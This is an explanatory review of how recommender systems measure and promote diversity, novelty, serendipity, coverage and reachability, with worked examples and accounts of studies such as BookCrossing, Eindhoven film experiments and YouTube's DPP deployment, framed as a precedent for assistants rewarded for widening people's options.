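# Diversity, novelty and serendipity in recommender systems as a precedent for assistants rewarded for widening human options

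## What recommenders optimize and how breadth is measured

A recommender system is software that selects and ranks items for a user, usually based on records of past behavior. Recommenders pick the next video on a streaming site, the order of posts in a social feed and the products shown beneath the one a shopper is viewing. Early recommenders were filters, such as GroupLens (1994), which helped people decide which messages in an online discussion were worth reading. *A survey on multi-objective recommender systems* (Jannach and Abdollahpouri, 2023) describes most of the research since then as increasingly sophisticated work on one problem, predicting what a given person will find relevant.

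A smaller group of researchers has also tried to make recommenders broaden what people see and consume. Their experience now matters outside shops and streaming services because AI agents can do similar work. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (2026) describes a large class of decisions in which an agent shortlists candidates and a person makes the final choice. Anyone who wants to reward such an assistant for widening a person's options has to choose a measure of breadth, and recommender researchers have spent two decades choosing such measures and seeing the results.

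### How a recommender learns from behavior

A recommender's data can be pictured as a very large table with a row for each user and a column for each film, song or video. Almost every cell is empty. The filled cells hold ratings, or stand-ins for ratings such as how many times someone played a song or how much of a video they watched. The recommender tries to guess the values of the empty cells.

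A classic way to do this is matrix factorization, which became prominent during the Netflix Prize, a contest in the 2000s to predict film ratings, and which is still in wide use. Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, set it out as follows. Each user u has a short list of numbers, p, and each item i has a list of the same length, q. The predicted rating is

$$\hat{r}_{ui} = q_i \cdot p_u + b_i + c_u + \mu$$

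Here μ is the overall average rating, b corrects for films that everyone rates high or low, and c corrects for generous and stingy raters. The product of the two lists, calculated by multiplying them number by number and adding the results, captures the match between this person and this film. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings. If people who like one space film tend to like others, the space films end up with similar lists, and so do their fans, without anyone labeling the numbers. The system then predicts a rating for everything the user has not seen and shows the N items with the highest predictions. A new rating changes the user's list, which changes the next recommendations.

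Large services now use neural networks that learn mostly from behavior users don't intend as ratings. *Values of User Exploration in Recommender Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes work at Google with a recommender that compresses a user's history into a list of numbers, then assigns a probability to each of 10 million items. The recommender's training signal is a form of engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, streams, watch time and return visits. The signal adds the user's later engagement to the immediate response.

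Accuracy means how well a recommender predicts what a user will choose or rate highly. Researchers measure it by hiding part of the record of users' choices and ratings, training the recommender on the rest and checking its predictions against the hidden part. Early on, they reported the mean absolute error, the average difference between predicted and actual star ratings. Today they mostly score the ranking, for instance by how well the top 50 items match what the user later consumed.

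This test became the standard because it needs only a file of old ratings, with no live users, and produces a single number that teams can compare. *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems* (Jannach, 2022) notes that most academic evaluation still uses a static dataset at a single point in time. This approach assumes that better predictions make a more valuable system, which is reasonable up to a point, since a recommender that cannot tell what people like is of little use.

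### How accuracy and feedback narrow what people see

Optimizing for accuracy can make recommendations less diverse. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (Peng, Raghavan and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to standard metrics ignoring that people consume only a few of the recommended items. Suppose a viewer wants science fiction on 60 percent of evenings and a documentary on the other 40 percent, and the screen has room for two films. Two science fiction films give an expected 1.2 films that suit the evening, while one of each gives exactly 1. A metric that counts matches therefore gives a higher score to the two science fiction films. But the viewer will watch only one film, so she needs at least one that suits the evening. The chance of that is 60 percent with two science fiction films and 100 percent with one of each.

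In Peng and colleagues' model, objectives produce diverse lists when they account for this limit and homogeneous ones when they ignore it. If the model is right, much of the supposed conflict between accuracy and diversity comes from a poorly chosen definition of accuracy.

Recommenders also create a feedback loop, in which recommendations shape the behavior that trains later recommendations. A film that the system does not show gets few views. The system then has little evidence that anyone wants the film, so its predicted rating stays unremarkable and the system keeps leaving it out. Meanwhile, the films it does show accumulate evidence in their favor, so the gap in evidence can widen even if no step is a mistake.

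Chaney and colleagues (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this feedback loop. The simulated users grew more alike, both across the whole population and between each user and their nearest neighbors, and repeating the loop strengthened the effect. The users who became most homogenized tended to get less utility from what they consumed.

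A newer simulation, from *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), is more realistic but harder to interpret. It started from the real purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 Last.fm users, then ran eight recommenders for 24 simulated months, retraining them as new data came in. At each purchase or play, a simulated user picked from a list of 20 recommendations with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise from a personal pool of popular items, old favorites and random unfamiliar items. Barlacchi and colleagues measured how concentrated each user's consumption was with a Gini coefficient, which is 0 when someone consumes all their items equally often and approaches 1 when one item among many accounts for nearly all their consumption.

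When Barlacchi and colleagues compared the end states, heavier use of recommendations mostly went with individuals spreading their consumption more evenly, strongly on Last.fm and mildly on Amazon. But across all Amazon customers, purchases concentrated on fewer products. With one algorithm, the Gini coefficient for the whole population rose from 0.71 at no adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. So individual diversity (the variety within one person's consumption) appeared to rise while collective diversity (the variety across a population) fell. At any fixed adoption rate, however, individual diversity kept falling over time under all eight recommenders. The researchers conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity was an artifact of comparing end states.

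That conclusion is sound as a warning about method, but it is weaker evidence against recommenders than it looks. The decline appears at every adoption rate Barlacchi and colleagues tested, including zero, so some of it must come from the habits they gave their simulated users. The Gini coefficient is also an odd measure of variety, because it covers only items the person has already consumed. Someone who plays only two bands, equally often, scores as perfectly even. Barlacchi and colleagues interpret one algorithm's improvement on Last.fm as listeners spreading their attention over artists they already played.

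An objective can narrow what people see even without a feedback loop. In one of the settings in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022), a recommender that learned from randomly chosen pairs of users and items, and so was outside the feedback loop, homogenized its users more than one that learned from its own recommendations. This result fits with what Peng and colleagues found.

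### Why researchers wanted more than accuracy

The best-known criticism of accuracy as a measure of recommenders comes from Herlocker, Konstan and colleagues (2004), in *Evaluating Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*. They imagined a grocery store whose recommender suggests bananas to every shopper without any in the cart. The prediction is accurate because almost everyone buys bananas, but the suggestion is useless because shoppers already know about bananas and have decided whether to buy them. Recommending the Beatles' White Album in a music store is even worse, since most people who want it own it and few buy a second copy. Herlocker and colleagues pointed out that the usual test encourages such recommendations. When researchers hide a person's past purchases and score an algorithm on rediscovering them, the most obvious recommendations score best.

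They proposed ranking items by the probability that a particular user will like an item divided by the probability that an average user will. If both probabilities are 95 percent for bananas, bananas score 1. An obscure record that she has a 30 percent chance of liking, against 1 percent for the average customer, scores 30. The record therefore ranks first, even though there is a 70 percent chance that she won't like it. Much of the later difficulty with breadth involves this same tradeoff between how specific a recommendation is to the user and how likely she is to like it.

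Another, less often quoted reason for looking beyond accuracy was that many algorithms, once properly tuned, reached about the same mean absolute error on film ratings. Researchers kept reporting about 0.73 on a five-point scale. People often give the same film a different rating the second time, so perhaps there was little accuracy left to gain.

In *Being accurate is not enough*, McNee and colleagues (2006) called the field's narrow focus on accuracy misguided and even detrimental, arguing that the most accurate recommendations are sometimes not the most useful.

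Neither paper established that breadth makes people better off. McNee and colleagues described their arguments as informal. Herlocker and colleagues cited mixed evidence. Users liked to see some items they already knew, which gave them confidence in the system, and they were more likely to say they would buy a familiar item than a novel one, but they tended to prefer novelty for free downloads. Jannach and Abdollahpouri observed in 2023 that a large fraction of published work still measures only accuracy, or accuracy and a small set of other metrics.

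### Five measures and four films

Researchers who want breadth need a way to quantify it, and several metrics exist. For example, a recommender might give a viewer who has watched only science fiction two more science fiction films, a drama and a documentary.

Diversity means how different the items in a list, or in a person's consumption, are from one another. The most popular way to put a number on it is average pairwise dissimilarity. For a list L of n items,

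$$D(L) = 1 - \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \mathrm{sim}(i,j)$$

where sim is the similarity of two items on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues use the simplest version, in which similarity is 1 for two items in the same category and 0 otherwise. Four films make six pairs. Only the two science fiction films match, so the average similarity is 1/6 and the dissimilarity is 5/6.

*A Critical Reexamination of Intra-List Distance and Dispersion* (Ohsaka, 2023) showed that a system that maximizes average distance may fill its list with near-duplicates. Suppose films are placed on a line from 0 (bleak) to 1 (cheerful), and a system chooses four. Two films at each end have an average distance of 2/3. Four evenly spaced films average only 5/9, although most people would surely call them more varied. An alternative is to score a list by the distance between its closest pair. The evenly spaced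 films then score 1/3 and the other set scores 0, but this measure ignores how far apart the remaining items are. The viewer's four films would score 0 because of the two science fiction films, whatever the other two were. Ohsaka proposes a measure that falls between these two, with an adjustable setting.

Shannon entropy, which comes from information theory, measures how evenly a person's consumption spreads over categories:

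$$H = -\sum_{g} p_g \log_2 p_g$$

where p is the share of consumption that falls in category g. If the viewer watches all four films, the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the entropy is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.5 bits. Four films from four genres would give 2 bits, and four from one genre would give 0. Entropy depends only on the shares and ignores how far apart the categories are. A person who divides her evenings between thrillers and crime dramas gets the same 1 bit as a person who divides them between thrillers and opera.

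Novelty means how unlikely a user is to know an item already. A recommender has no record of what people know, so researchers usually estimate novelty from an item's unpopularity. Zhou and colleagues (2008), in *Solving the apparent diversity-accuracy dilemma of recommender systems*, used a quantity called self-information:

$$I(a) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{users who consumed } a}{\text{all users}}$$

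A film that half of all users have seen carries 1 bit of novelty, and each halving of the audience adds a bit, so a film that 1 in 64 have seen carries 6 bits. If the two science fiction films have reached 1/2 and 1/4 of users, the drama 1/8 and the documentary 1/64, the average novelty of the list is (1 + 2 + 3 + 6) / 4 = 3 bits. A film's self-information is the same for every viewer, but a fan may know many obscure science fiction films and still have missed last year's most popular drama.

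Catalog coverage is the share of all items that the system ever recommends to anyone:

$$\text{Coverage} = \frac{\text{distinct items across all users' lists}}{\text{items in the catalog}}$$

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ge, Delgado-Battenfeld and Jannach, 2010) computes catalog coverage over all the lists a system produces in some period. In a catalog of 1,000 films, one viewer's list of four films covers 0.4 percent. A second viewer's list raises coverage to 0.8 percent if it contains four different films, but adds nothing if it contains the same four.

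Coverage describes the system as a whole, so it can be perfect even when every individual list is monotonous. If a catalog has 16 films, four in each of four genres, and four viewers with different favorite genres each get all the films in their favorite, coverage is 100 percent but the dissimilarity of every list is 0. Full coverage may not be desirable either. Herlocker and colleagues observe that a good algorithm should never recommend an item that interests nobody, so they want researchers to consider coverage only together with accuracy. Ge and colleagues propose a weighted version that counts only items that could be useful to the person receiving the list.

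Serendipity is the quality of a recommendation that is both unexpected for this user and welcome. Herlocker and colleagues separate it from novelty with the case of a favorite director. If the system recommends a film by that director which the user had not heard of, the film is novel, but the user would probably have found it anyway. A film by an unfamiliar director is more likely to be serendipitous. Chen and colleagues turn the idea into a share:

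$$S(L) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{a \in L} \mathbf{1}[\,a \text{ is outside the user's history and the user enjoys } a\,]$$

The bracket is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. An item is outside the history if the user has never consumed anything in its category, and positive feedback is used as the measure of enjoyment. The viewer has never watched a drama or a documentary. The drama bores her but she likes the documentary, so serendipity is 1/4.

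Ge and colleagues' measure gives a different result for the same evening. They remove the items that a primitive prediction model would also have recommended, then calculate the share of the remaining items that were useful. If the primitive model would have picked the two science fiction films, only the drama and the documentary remain. One of those was useful, so serendipity is 1/2. Whether either number matches what users report has to be tested separately.

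### How the measures disagree

These five numbers measure different things. The table compares the viewer's list with two others that the same recommender might have given her.

| List | Dissimilarity | Genre entropy, if she watches all four | Average novelty | Serendipity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two science fiction films, a drama and a documentary | 5/6 | 1.5 bits | 3 bits | 1/4 |
| Four science fiction films that 1 in 64 users have seen | 0 | 0 bits | 6 bits | 0 |
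| Four hits from four genres that half of users have seen; she enjoys only the science fiction film | 1 | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 |

The list of obscure science fiction scores highest on novelty, the list of hits scores highest on dissimilarity and entropy, and the original list scores highest on serendipity. Catalog coverage is 0.4 percent for all three lists.

Chen and colleagues found the same kind of split in real data. They wanted to increase exploration, which means showing items whose appeal to the user is uncertain, to learn about the user or to introduce new interests. One method pushed the recommender's probabilities toward a uniform distribution, and another gave the recommender a larger reward when a user enjoyed something from an unfamiliar topic. On held-out user histories, the uniform push at a moderate setting and the topic reward both raised topic dissimilarity from 0.784 to about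 0.86, and both lowered accuracy somewhat. Serendipity fell from 0.037 to 0.033 with the uniform push but rose to 0.044 with the topic reward. Only the uniform push raised novelty. At its strongest setting, it produced the highest dissimilarity of all, 0.909, but serendipity fell to 0.021, so choosing a version by topic diversity alone would have selected the one that was worst at finding things people liked.

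The measures often move together. Kaminskas and Bridge (2016), in *Diversity, serendipity, novelty, and coverage*, re-ranked lists for one goal at a time and measured the effect on the others. Diversity calculated from ratings correlated positively with novelty, and more novelty improved coverage. An engineer who pursues one goal may therefore also make some progress on another.

Ge and colleagues claim that a rise in serendipity will also raise catalog coverage, which seems too strong. If a system started recommending one well-loved documentary to every science fiction fan, serendipity could rise for all of them. But coverage would not change if the system already recommended that documentary to other viewers.

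Each number also depends on the choice of categories. Sorting the four films into fiction and nonfiction makes three of the six pairs match, which lowers dissimilarity to 1/2 and entropy to 0.81 bits. Splitting science fiction into space opera and dystopia, with one film in each, raises dissimilarity to 1 and entropy to 2 bits. If the categories go by subject and the documentary is about the Moon landings, it falls under "space", which is already in the viewer's history. Serendipity then drops from 1/4 to 0, although she enjoyed the documentary just as much.

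Novelty and coverage also depend on whether we count films or genres. The documentary has a novelty of 6 bits as a film, but its genre has only 1 bit if half of all users have watched a documentary. Four films cover 0.4 percent of a catalog of a thousand titles, while their three genres cover a quarter of a list of twelve.

These choices also affect measurements in practice. Chen and colleagues sorted items into 10,000 topic clusters, based on which items the same users consumed one after another, and also grouped them by content provider. The same baseline recommendations had a dissimilarity of 0.784 by topic and 0.903 by provider. The share of items counted as surprising also depended on how much of a user's history they considered. When an item counted as surprising if its topic was absent from the past day, 36 percent of cases in the training data qualified for the extra reward. In the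 same data, the figure was 19 percent with a week of history and 12 percent with a year.

A recommender rewarded for such a number can earn the same credit for items that people find different as for items that happen to fall on opposite sides of a category boundary.

### Offered, consumed and available

If the viewer watches only the two science fiction films, the list she was shown still has a genre entropy of 1.5 bits, but her consumption has an entropy of 0. Breadth offered is the variety in what a system shows a person, and breadth consumed is the variety in what the person takes up. A change in one is weak evidence of a change in the other.

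Dissimilarity and entropy can describe either what a recommender offers or what users choose, depending on which list a researcher measures. Catalog coverage describes only what is offered. Serendipity requires both an offer and a favorable response to it.

Breadth available is the range of things a person could have if she chose, and none of the five measures counts it. A documentary that she could call up in ten seconds but never does adds nothing to her consumption, and if the system recommends it to no one, it adds nothing to coverage either. It may still have option value for her, which is the worth of having an alternative available whether or not anyone uses it.

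Dean and colleagues proposed a way to measure part of this. Among recommender metrics, theirs is probably the closest to empowerment, a formal measure of how much a person's actions can influence future states of the world. They define an item as reachable if some allowed change to a user's ratings would cause the system to recommend it. The system might allow her to edit old ratings or react to the latest batch of suggestions. Her amount of recourse is the share of unseen items that she can reach.

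Some items can never be anyone's top recommendation. Suppose a model describes each film with a single number, has no correction terms, and places three films at −1, 0.5 and 1. The film at 1 gets the highest prediction for any viewer whose own number is positive, and the film at −1 gets it for any viewer whose number is negative, so no set of ratings will bring the film at 0.5 to the top. Dean and colleagues proved the general result that when a system shows one item at a time, the only available items are those at the corners of the shape that encloses all the items in the model's space.

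They then audited models they had trained on about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films from MovieLens, an online film recommender. With 16 numbers per film, about 60 percent of the films were available to users with a history of fewer than 100 films. With 256 or more, about 99 percent were, and both shares are lower bounds. The unavailable films had fewer ratings and lower average ratings than the available ones. The feedback loop may keep them unavailable, since a film that the system never recommends is less likely to collect the ratings that might change its position.

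A larger model gave more recourse to people with long histories to edit, but smaller models gave more to users who could only react to five new films. Five random films gave these users slightly more recourse than the five with the highest predicted ratings. The experiment covered 100 users and only the 1,000 most-rated films, so it probably overstates how much recourse people have.

Many recommenders choose partly at random, and for these a simple yes or no about whether an item is reachable is too crude. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, therefore compute the highest probability of a recommendation that any allowed action a could bring about:

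$$\rho^{*}(u,i) = \max_{a}\; P(\text{the system recommends } i \text{ to } u \text{ after action } a)$$

Curmei and colleagues compare this best-case probability with the default probability, which applies when the user makes no special effort. The number of items whose default probability is better than a uniform random pick measures the breadth offered, and the number whose best-case probability is better than that measures the breadth available. For the viewer with a catalog of 1,000 films, the system might favor 40 films by default and 300 in the best case, while she watches two. If the best-case number were also 40, the limit would come from the system's design, whatever she did. They argue that avoiding this limit does not inherently require a designer to give up accuracy.

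A great advantage of the method is that it requires no theory of how people behave, but its best case can be very optimistic. Reaching a particular documentary might require the viewer to give bad ratings to a dozen films she loves, which few people would think of doing or want to do. Dean and colleagues allow for this by measuring the difficulty of each path by how far the new ratings would have to depart from her existing or predicted ones. Reachability also leaves out routes outside the recommender, such as a search box or a friend.

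Both papers also consider only a single round of interaction, whereas people use recommenders for years. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) extends the measure to several rounds, past or future. The backward-looking version covers edits to the last k steps of a user's history. In the forward-looking version, the user can give any ratings she likes for the next k steps, but the recommender still chooses what she rates.

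## Diversified book and film lists

The simplest way to make recommendations more varied is to rearrange the recommender's output without changing the recommender itself. The recommender scores every item as usual, and a second program then fills the list from the high scorers, skipping items too similar to those already in it. This method, called re-ranking, is easy to add to a working system, and it gave researchers an early way to test whether people like varied lists.

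### Maximal marginal relevance

The best-known re-ranking rule comes from search engines. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, wanted to stop searches from returning page after page of near-copies. They argued that a document should rank high only if it is relevant to the query and also unlike the documents above it. Their rule, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), fills a list one place at a time, and at each step picks the item

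$$\arg\max_{i \in R \setminus S} \left[ \lambda\, \mathrm{rel}(i) - (1-\lambda) \max_{j \in S} \mathrm{sim}(i,j) \right]$$

R is the set of candidates and S is the set of items already picked. The first term is the item's relevance, which in a recommender is its predicted appeal to the user. The second term is its similarity to the picked item it most resembles. The weight λ runs from 0, where only dissimilarity counts, to 1, where the rule reproduces the ordinary ranking.

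Suppose a recommender has scored five films for a science fiction fan and must choose three to list, with λ set to 0.7. Three science fiction films score 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, a drama scores 0.60, and a documentary about spaceflight scores 0.50. Each science fiction film has a similarity of 0.9 to the other two, 0.2 to the drama and 0.3 to the documentary. The drama and the documentary have a similarity of 0.1.

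The top science fiction film goes first, since the list has no films yet for it to resemble. The remaining films then score as follows.

| Film | Score for second place | Score for third place |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction, 0.85 | 0.7 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.325 | 0.325 |
| Science fiction, 0.80 | 0.7 × 0.80 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Drama, 0.60 | 0.7 × 0.60 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36 | already picked |
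| Documentary, 0.50 | 0.7 × 0.50 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.26 | 0.26 |

The drama ranks second and another science fiction film ranks third. With λ at 0.5, the documentary would rank third instead, scoring 0.10 against −0.025 for the better of the two remaining science fiction films.

The formula does not determine the right value of λ. Carbonell and Goldstein wanted users to set it, starting a search at about 0.3 to get an overview and then moving to about 0.7 to focus on what mattered. They had five undergraduates compare MMR with an ordinary ranking, without knowing how either worked. Four chose MMR for a search task, but the students preferred the ordinary ranking for looking through closely related documents. A pilot that small can't establish much, and people searching for information may want different things from people choosing a novel.

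### Two thousand readers on BookCrossing

In *Improving Recommendation Lists Through Topic Diversification*, Ziegler, McNee and colleagues (2005) brought re-ranking to recommenders and tested it on a much larger group. They complained that Amazon was recommending only Heinlein to one of them and only Tolkien to another. Each suggestion looked fine by itself, but the list was poor.

They worked with BookCrossing, a site whose members exchange books and share their experiences of them. After discarding rarely mentioned books and members with few ratings, they had 361,349 ratings of 6,708 books by 10,339 people. They used these to build two recommenders. User-based collaborative filtering finds members whose ratings resemble the reader's and recommends books that those members liked. Item-based collaborative filtering, the kind Amazon used, recommends books similar to those the reader already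 likes. It treats two books as similar if the same people tend to rate both and rate them alike.

Their topic diversification algorithm starts from a recommender's 50 best books and produces a list of ten. The top book keeps its place. For each later place, the algorithm ranks all the remaining books by how much they differ from the books already chosen, with the most different book first. It then combines this ranking with the original one:

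$$\text{score}(b) = (1-\Theta) \times \text{relevance rank of } b + \Theta \times \text{dissimilarity rank of } b$$

The book with the lowest score gets the place. Raising Θ, the diversification factor, increases variety, whereas raising λ reduces it. Suppose one book ranks 2nd for relevance and 40th for dissimilarity, and another ranks 12th and 5th. With Θ at 0.3, they score 13.4 and 9.9, so the second book gets the place despite being less relevant. With Θ at 0.1, they score 5.8 and 11.3, so the first book gets it.

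Ziegler and colleagues judged how alike two books were using Amazon's classification of books into 13,525 topics. Amazon had designed it for browsing, and some of its branches sorted authors within a genre by the first letter of their surname, so two science fiction books could count as more alike because both authors' surnames began with G. Ziegler and colleagues thought the effect was small.

They first ran the standard accuracy test, which the method failed. Diversification lowered accuracy for both recommenders, most steeply between Θ = 0.2 and Θ = 0.4, and hurt the item-based one more.

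Over three weeks, 2,125 members then completed an online survey. Each saw one list of ten books from one of the two recommenders at one of six levels of Θ (0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9), an average of about 177 people per combination. Participants rated their interest in individual books, said whether the list reflected a broad or narrow range of their reading interests, and rated the list as a whole.

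Readers' interest in the individual books fell as Θ rose, in line with the accuracy test. With the item-based recommender, the range they perceived in the list jumped at Θ = 0.3 and then barely changed, although the lists kept getting more varied by the researchers' measure. With the user-based recommender, perceived range rose slowly and reached about the same level only at 0.9. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that people stop noticing extra variety beyond a certain amount, and that readers who saw little they wanted also rated the list's range poorly.

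The effect of diversification on satisfaction with the whole list depended on the recommender. For item-based lists, satisfaction rose to a peak at Θ = 0.4, then declined, and at 0.9 it was lower than without diversification. For user-based lists, diversification made no measurable difference. Item-based lists were slightly less satisfying than user-based ones before diversification, but more satisfying at Θ = 0.3 to 0.4. At these levels, on average no more than three of the ten books differed from the original list.

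The most likely reason for the split is that item-based recommenders are more prone to the all-Tolkien list. If so, the experiment shows only that variety improves a list that was too narrow, not that people want more variety in general.

This study offers limited evidence that diversity improves satisfaction, though people often cite it as proof. The peak for item-based lists appeared in only one of two recommenders and was significant only at p < 0.1, a looser standard than the usual 0.05. The average scores for whole lists were all between 3 and 3.6 on a five-point scale, so the gains were at most a few tenths of a point.

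Ziegler and colleagues based a second argument on a regression. Readers' interest in the individual books and the perceived range of the list each predicted overall satisfaction, and together they accounted for about 30 percent of its variation. These relationships were statistically very strong. But each reader answered all the questions in one sitting, so the relationships may partly reflect readers in a generous mood rating everything highly.

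When participants rated individual books, they could mark a book as already read, and the researchers coded this answer as 5, above the 4 for "very much" interested. If those codes went into the averages, a list full of books the reader already knew would have scored very well. Diversification may then have lowered the average ratings partly by removing obvious suggestions, like the bananas that Herlocker and colleagues complained about.

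### Films of equal predicted quality

On BookCrossing, more variety always came with less appealing books, so the survey could not separate their effects. Martijn Willemsen and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology used matrix factorization to separate them.

Researchers call the numbers that describe each film in such a model its latent features. Films with very different features can get the same predicted rating. For a viewer whose numbers are (1, 1), films at (3, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 3) all get a match of 4, ignoring the correction terms, even though the first and last are far apart. A researcher can therefore make one list of films with similar features and another of films with widely varied features, while keeping the predicted ratings roughly equal. This method also doesn't rely on genre labels, since the features come from the ratings.

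Willemsen, Knijnenburg and colleagues (2011) tested this on film viewers in *Using latent features diversification to reduce choice difficulty in recommendation lists*, and Willemsen, Graus and Knijnenburg (2016) developed it into a series of experiments in *Understanding the role of latent feature diversification on choice difficulty and satisfaction*. In the first of these experiments, participants found the spread-out lists more diverse, more attractive and easier to choose from. Predicted quality was about the same, so differences in film quality can't easily explain the result. The result also suggests that viewers recognize differences in the feature space as variety, which was not certain because the features have no labels.

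In the second experiment, participants also rated their satisfaction with the film they picked. Diversifying the list could raise their satisfaction, most clearly when the list was short.

The last experiment is the most relevant to anyone running a real service, because it compared diversified lists with the ordinary list of items with the highest predicted ratings. Choosing from short, diverse lists took less effort, and people were just as satisfied with their choices, even though the ordinary lists had higher predicted ratings.

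These results fit the framework in *Explaining the user experience of recommender systems* (Knijnenburg, Willemsen and colleagues, 2012), which links a system's features to users' behavior through what users perceive. On this view, variety that a viewer doesn't notice should add little to her satisfaction. This would explain why the item-based lists on BookCrossing gained nothing from diversification after perceived range stopped rising.

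Satisfaction in these experiments means satisfaction with a choice. It does not show whether the participant liked the film when she watched it, or whether she chose differently the following week.

### Whether more options help

Willemsen and colleagues were interested in diversity partly because of choice overload, the idea that a large set of options can make choosing harder and leave people less satisfied with their choice. The most famous evidence is Iyengar and Lepper's *When Choice Is Demotivating* (2000), in which a grocery store offered tastings of either 24 jams or 6. The larger display drew more shoppers, but about 30 percent of those who stopped at the small display bought jam, compared with 3 percent at the large one.

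Recommenders seem especially prone to this problem, because a good one produces long lists of things that the user would like about equally. Bollen, Knijnenburg and colleagues (2010), in *Understanding Choice Overload in Recommender Systems*, gave people one of three film lists: their top five predicted films, their top twenty, or the top five followed by fifteen weaker ones. People found the top twenty more attractive than the top five, but also harder to choose from. The two effects canceled out, and participants with the top twenty were no more satisfied with their choice than those with the top five, despite spending longer looking.

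This result is weaker than the jam study's, since the extra options didn't help but did no clear harm. Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010) also found little overall effect when they combined 50 experiments in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*. The average effect was almost exactly zero, but results varied widely, with some experiments finding overload and others finding that people did better with more options.

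Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015), in *Choice Overload: A Conceptual Review and Meta-Analysis*, argued that overload follows a pattern that the average effect doesn't show. In their analysis, overload was more likely when the options were hard to compare, when the task was difficult, when people were unsure what they wanted, and when they had to choose rather than just browse. Misuraca and colleagues (2024) also describe many conditions that strengthen or weaken the effect, including traits of the person choosing. With this many conditions, any result is easy to explain afterwards, so the pattern is more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting what will happen with a particular product.

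Layout may matter less than designers hope. *Examining Choice Overload across Single-list and Multi-list User Interfaces* (2022) tested a single list of recipes, a grid, and several themed lists on 150 participants. It did not find the differences in choice difficulty and satisfaction that earlier studies had found between such layouts.

The number of options is therefore a poor measure of how well a system serves people choosing. Showing twenty similar films instead of five adds little, and five different films can serve a viewer as well as the usual list of top-ranked films, with less effort. All of these experiments, though, varied what people saw at one time. A viewer shown five films can still search for the other ten thousand, and overload research gives no reason to remove those from the catalog.

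### YouTube and the determinant

MMR compares each candidate with only its nearest neighbor in the list. A determinantal point process (DPP) scores the whole set together. It is a probability distribution over sets of items, in which a set S has probability

$$P(S) \propto \det(L_S), \qquad L_{ii} = q_i^2, \qquad L_{ij} = q_i\, q_j\, s_{ij}$$

where q is an item's quality, s is the similarity between two items, and the determinant covers only the rows and columns of L that belong to the set. For two items it works out as

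$$\det(L_S) = q_i^2\, q_j^2\, (1 - s_{ij}^2)$$

The first part grows with the items' quality, and the bracket shrinks toward zero as the items become more alike. If each item is drawn as an arrow, with quality as its length and content as its direction, the determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram that two arrows span, or the squared volume when there are more items. Two long arrows that point almost the same way span little area.

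The table applies this to the five films from the MMR example. Its rows are the lists MMR produced with λ set to 1, 0.7 and 0.5.

| Set | Quality part | Dissimilarity part | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three science fiction films | 0.375 | 0.028 | 0.010 |
| Two science fiction films and the drama | 0.211 | 0.182 | 0.038 |
| One science fiction film, the drama and the documentary | 0.073 | 0.872 | 0.064 |

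The most varied set has the lowest quality but is still about six times as probable as the set of three science fiction films. A set containing an exact duplicate has a determinant of zero, however different its other members are, so a DPP avoids the fault that Ohsaka found in average pairwise dissimilarity.

There are about 17 trillion ways to pick 10 videos from 100 candidates, so a live service cannot score every list and has to approximate the best one, typically by adding one item at a time.

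Wilhelm, Ramanathan and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Diversified Recommendations on YouTube with Determinantal Point Processes*, used a determinantal point process to diversify recommendations on YouTube's homepage. They trained the model on examples of user preferences instead of writing rules about how many similar videos a page may hold. On live homepage traffic, they found substantial increases in both short-term and long-term engagement. They warned that recommendations can easily seem worse if a model's definition of diversity doesn't match what users perceive as diverse. Dokoupil, Boratto and Peska describe the understanding of how users perceive diversity as limited.

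This is a different kind of evidence from the surveys. It shows that people used YouTube more when the page was more varied, and that the gain lasted beyond the first impression. It does not show that they liked the page more or that their tastes broadened.

A later YouTube experiment came closer to measuring breadth. In *Beyond Item Dissimilarities*, Wang, Soldo and colleagues (2024) diversified recommendations by what a user might be in the mood for. Their main test used two intents, watching a channel the user had never watched and watching a familiar one. A model estimates the probability of each intent from signals such as session length and time of day. After placing a video on the page, the algorithm lowers the probability of the intent behind it, as if the user had rejected the video. The next place is then more likely to go to a video that serves the other intent.

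Daily active users rose by 0.05 percent compared with YouTube's existing system. A measure that YouTube calls overall user enjoyment, which combines time spent, survey answers and checks on content quality, rose by 0.09 percent. Both increases were statistically significant but tiny, although YouTube had already optimized the comparison page as a whole.

People's viewing also became more varied. They watched videos from more topic clusters, engaged more with channels new to them, and returned to those channels more often, which suggests that their interest lasted beyond a single click. These differences grew during the experiment. Wang and colleagues take the growth as a sign of continuing discovery. They may be right, but it could also come from the feedback loop, since each new channel a person watches becomes part of the history that later recommendations draw on.

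The system recommended more videos from unfamiliar channels to people its model judged likely to explore than to people it judged unlikely to. This probably helps explain why the added novelty did not drive users away, but it also means that the system did least to broaden the viewing of people who seemed least inclined to do so themselves.

Other companies have found larger effects. *CAViaR* (2023) describes a system for Facebook video that estimates how much a lack of variety around an item lowers engagement with it, and adjusts the item's score accordingly. In a live test, engagement rose by 1.7 percent and daily active users by 1.5 percent. Companies count active users differently and start from different systems, so the gap between these figures and YouTube's is weak evidence of which method is better.

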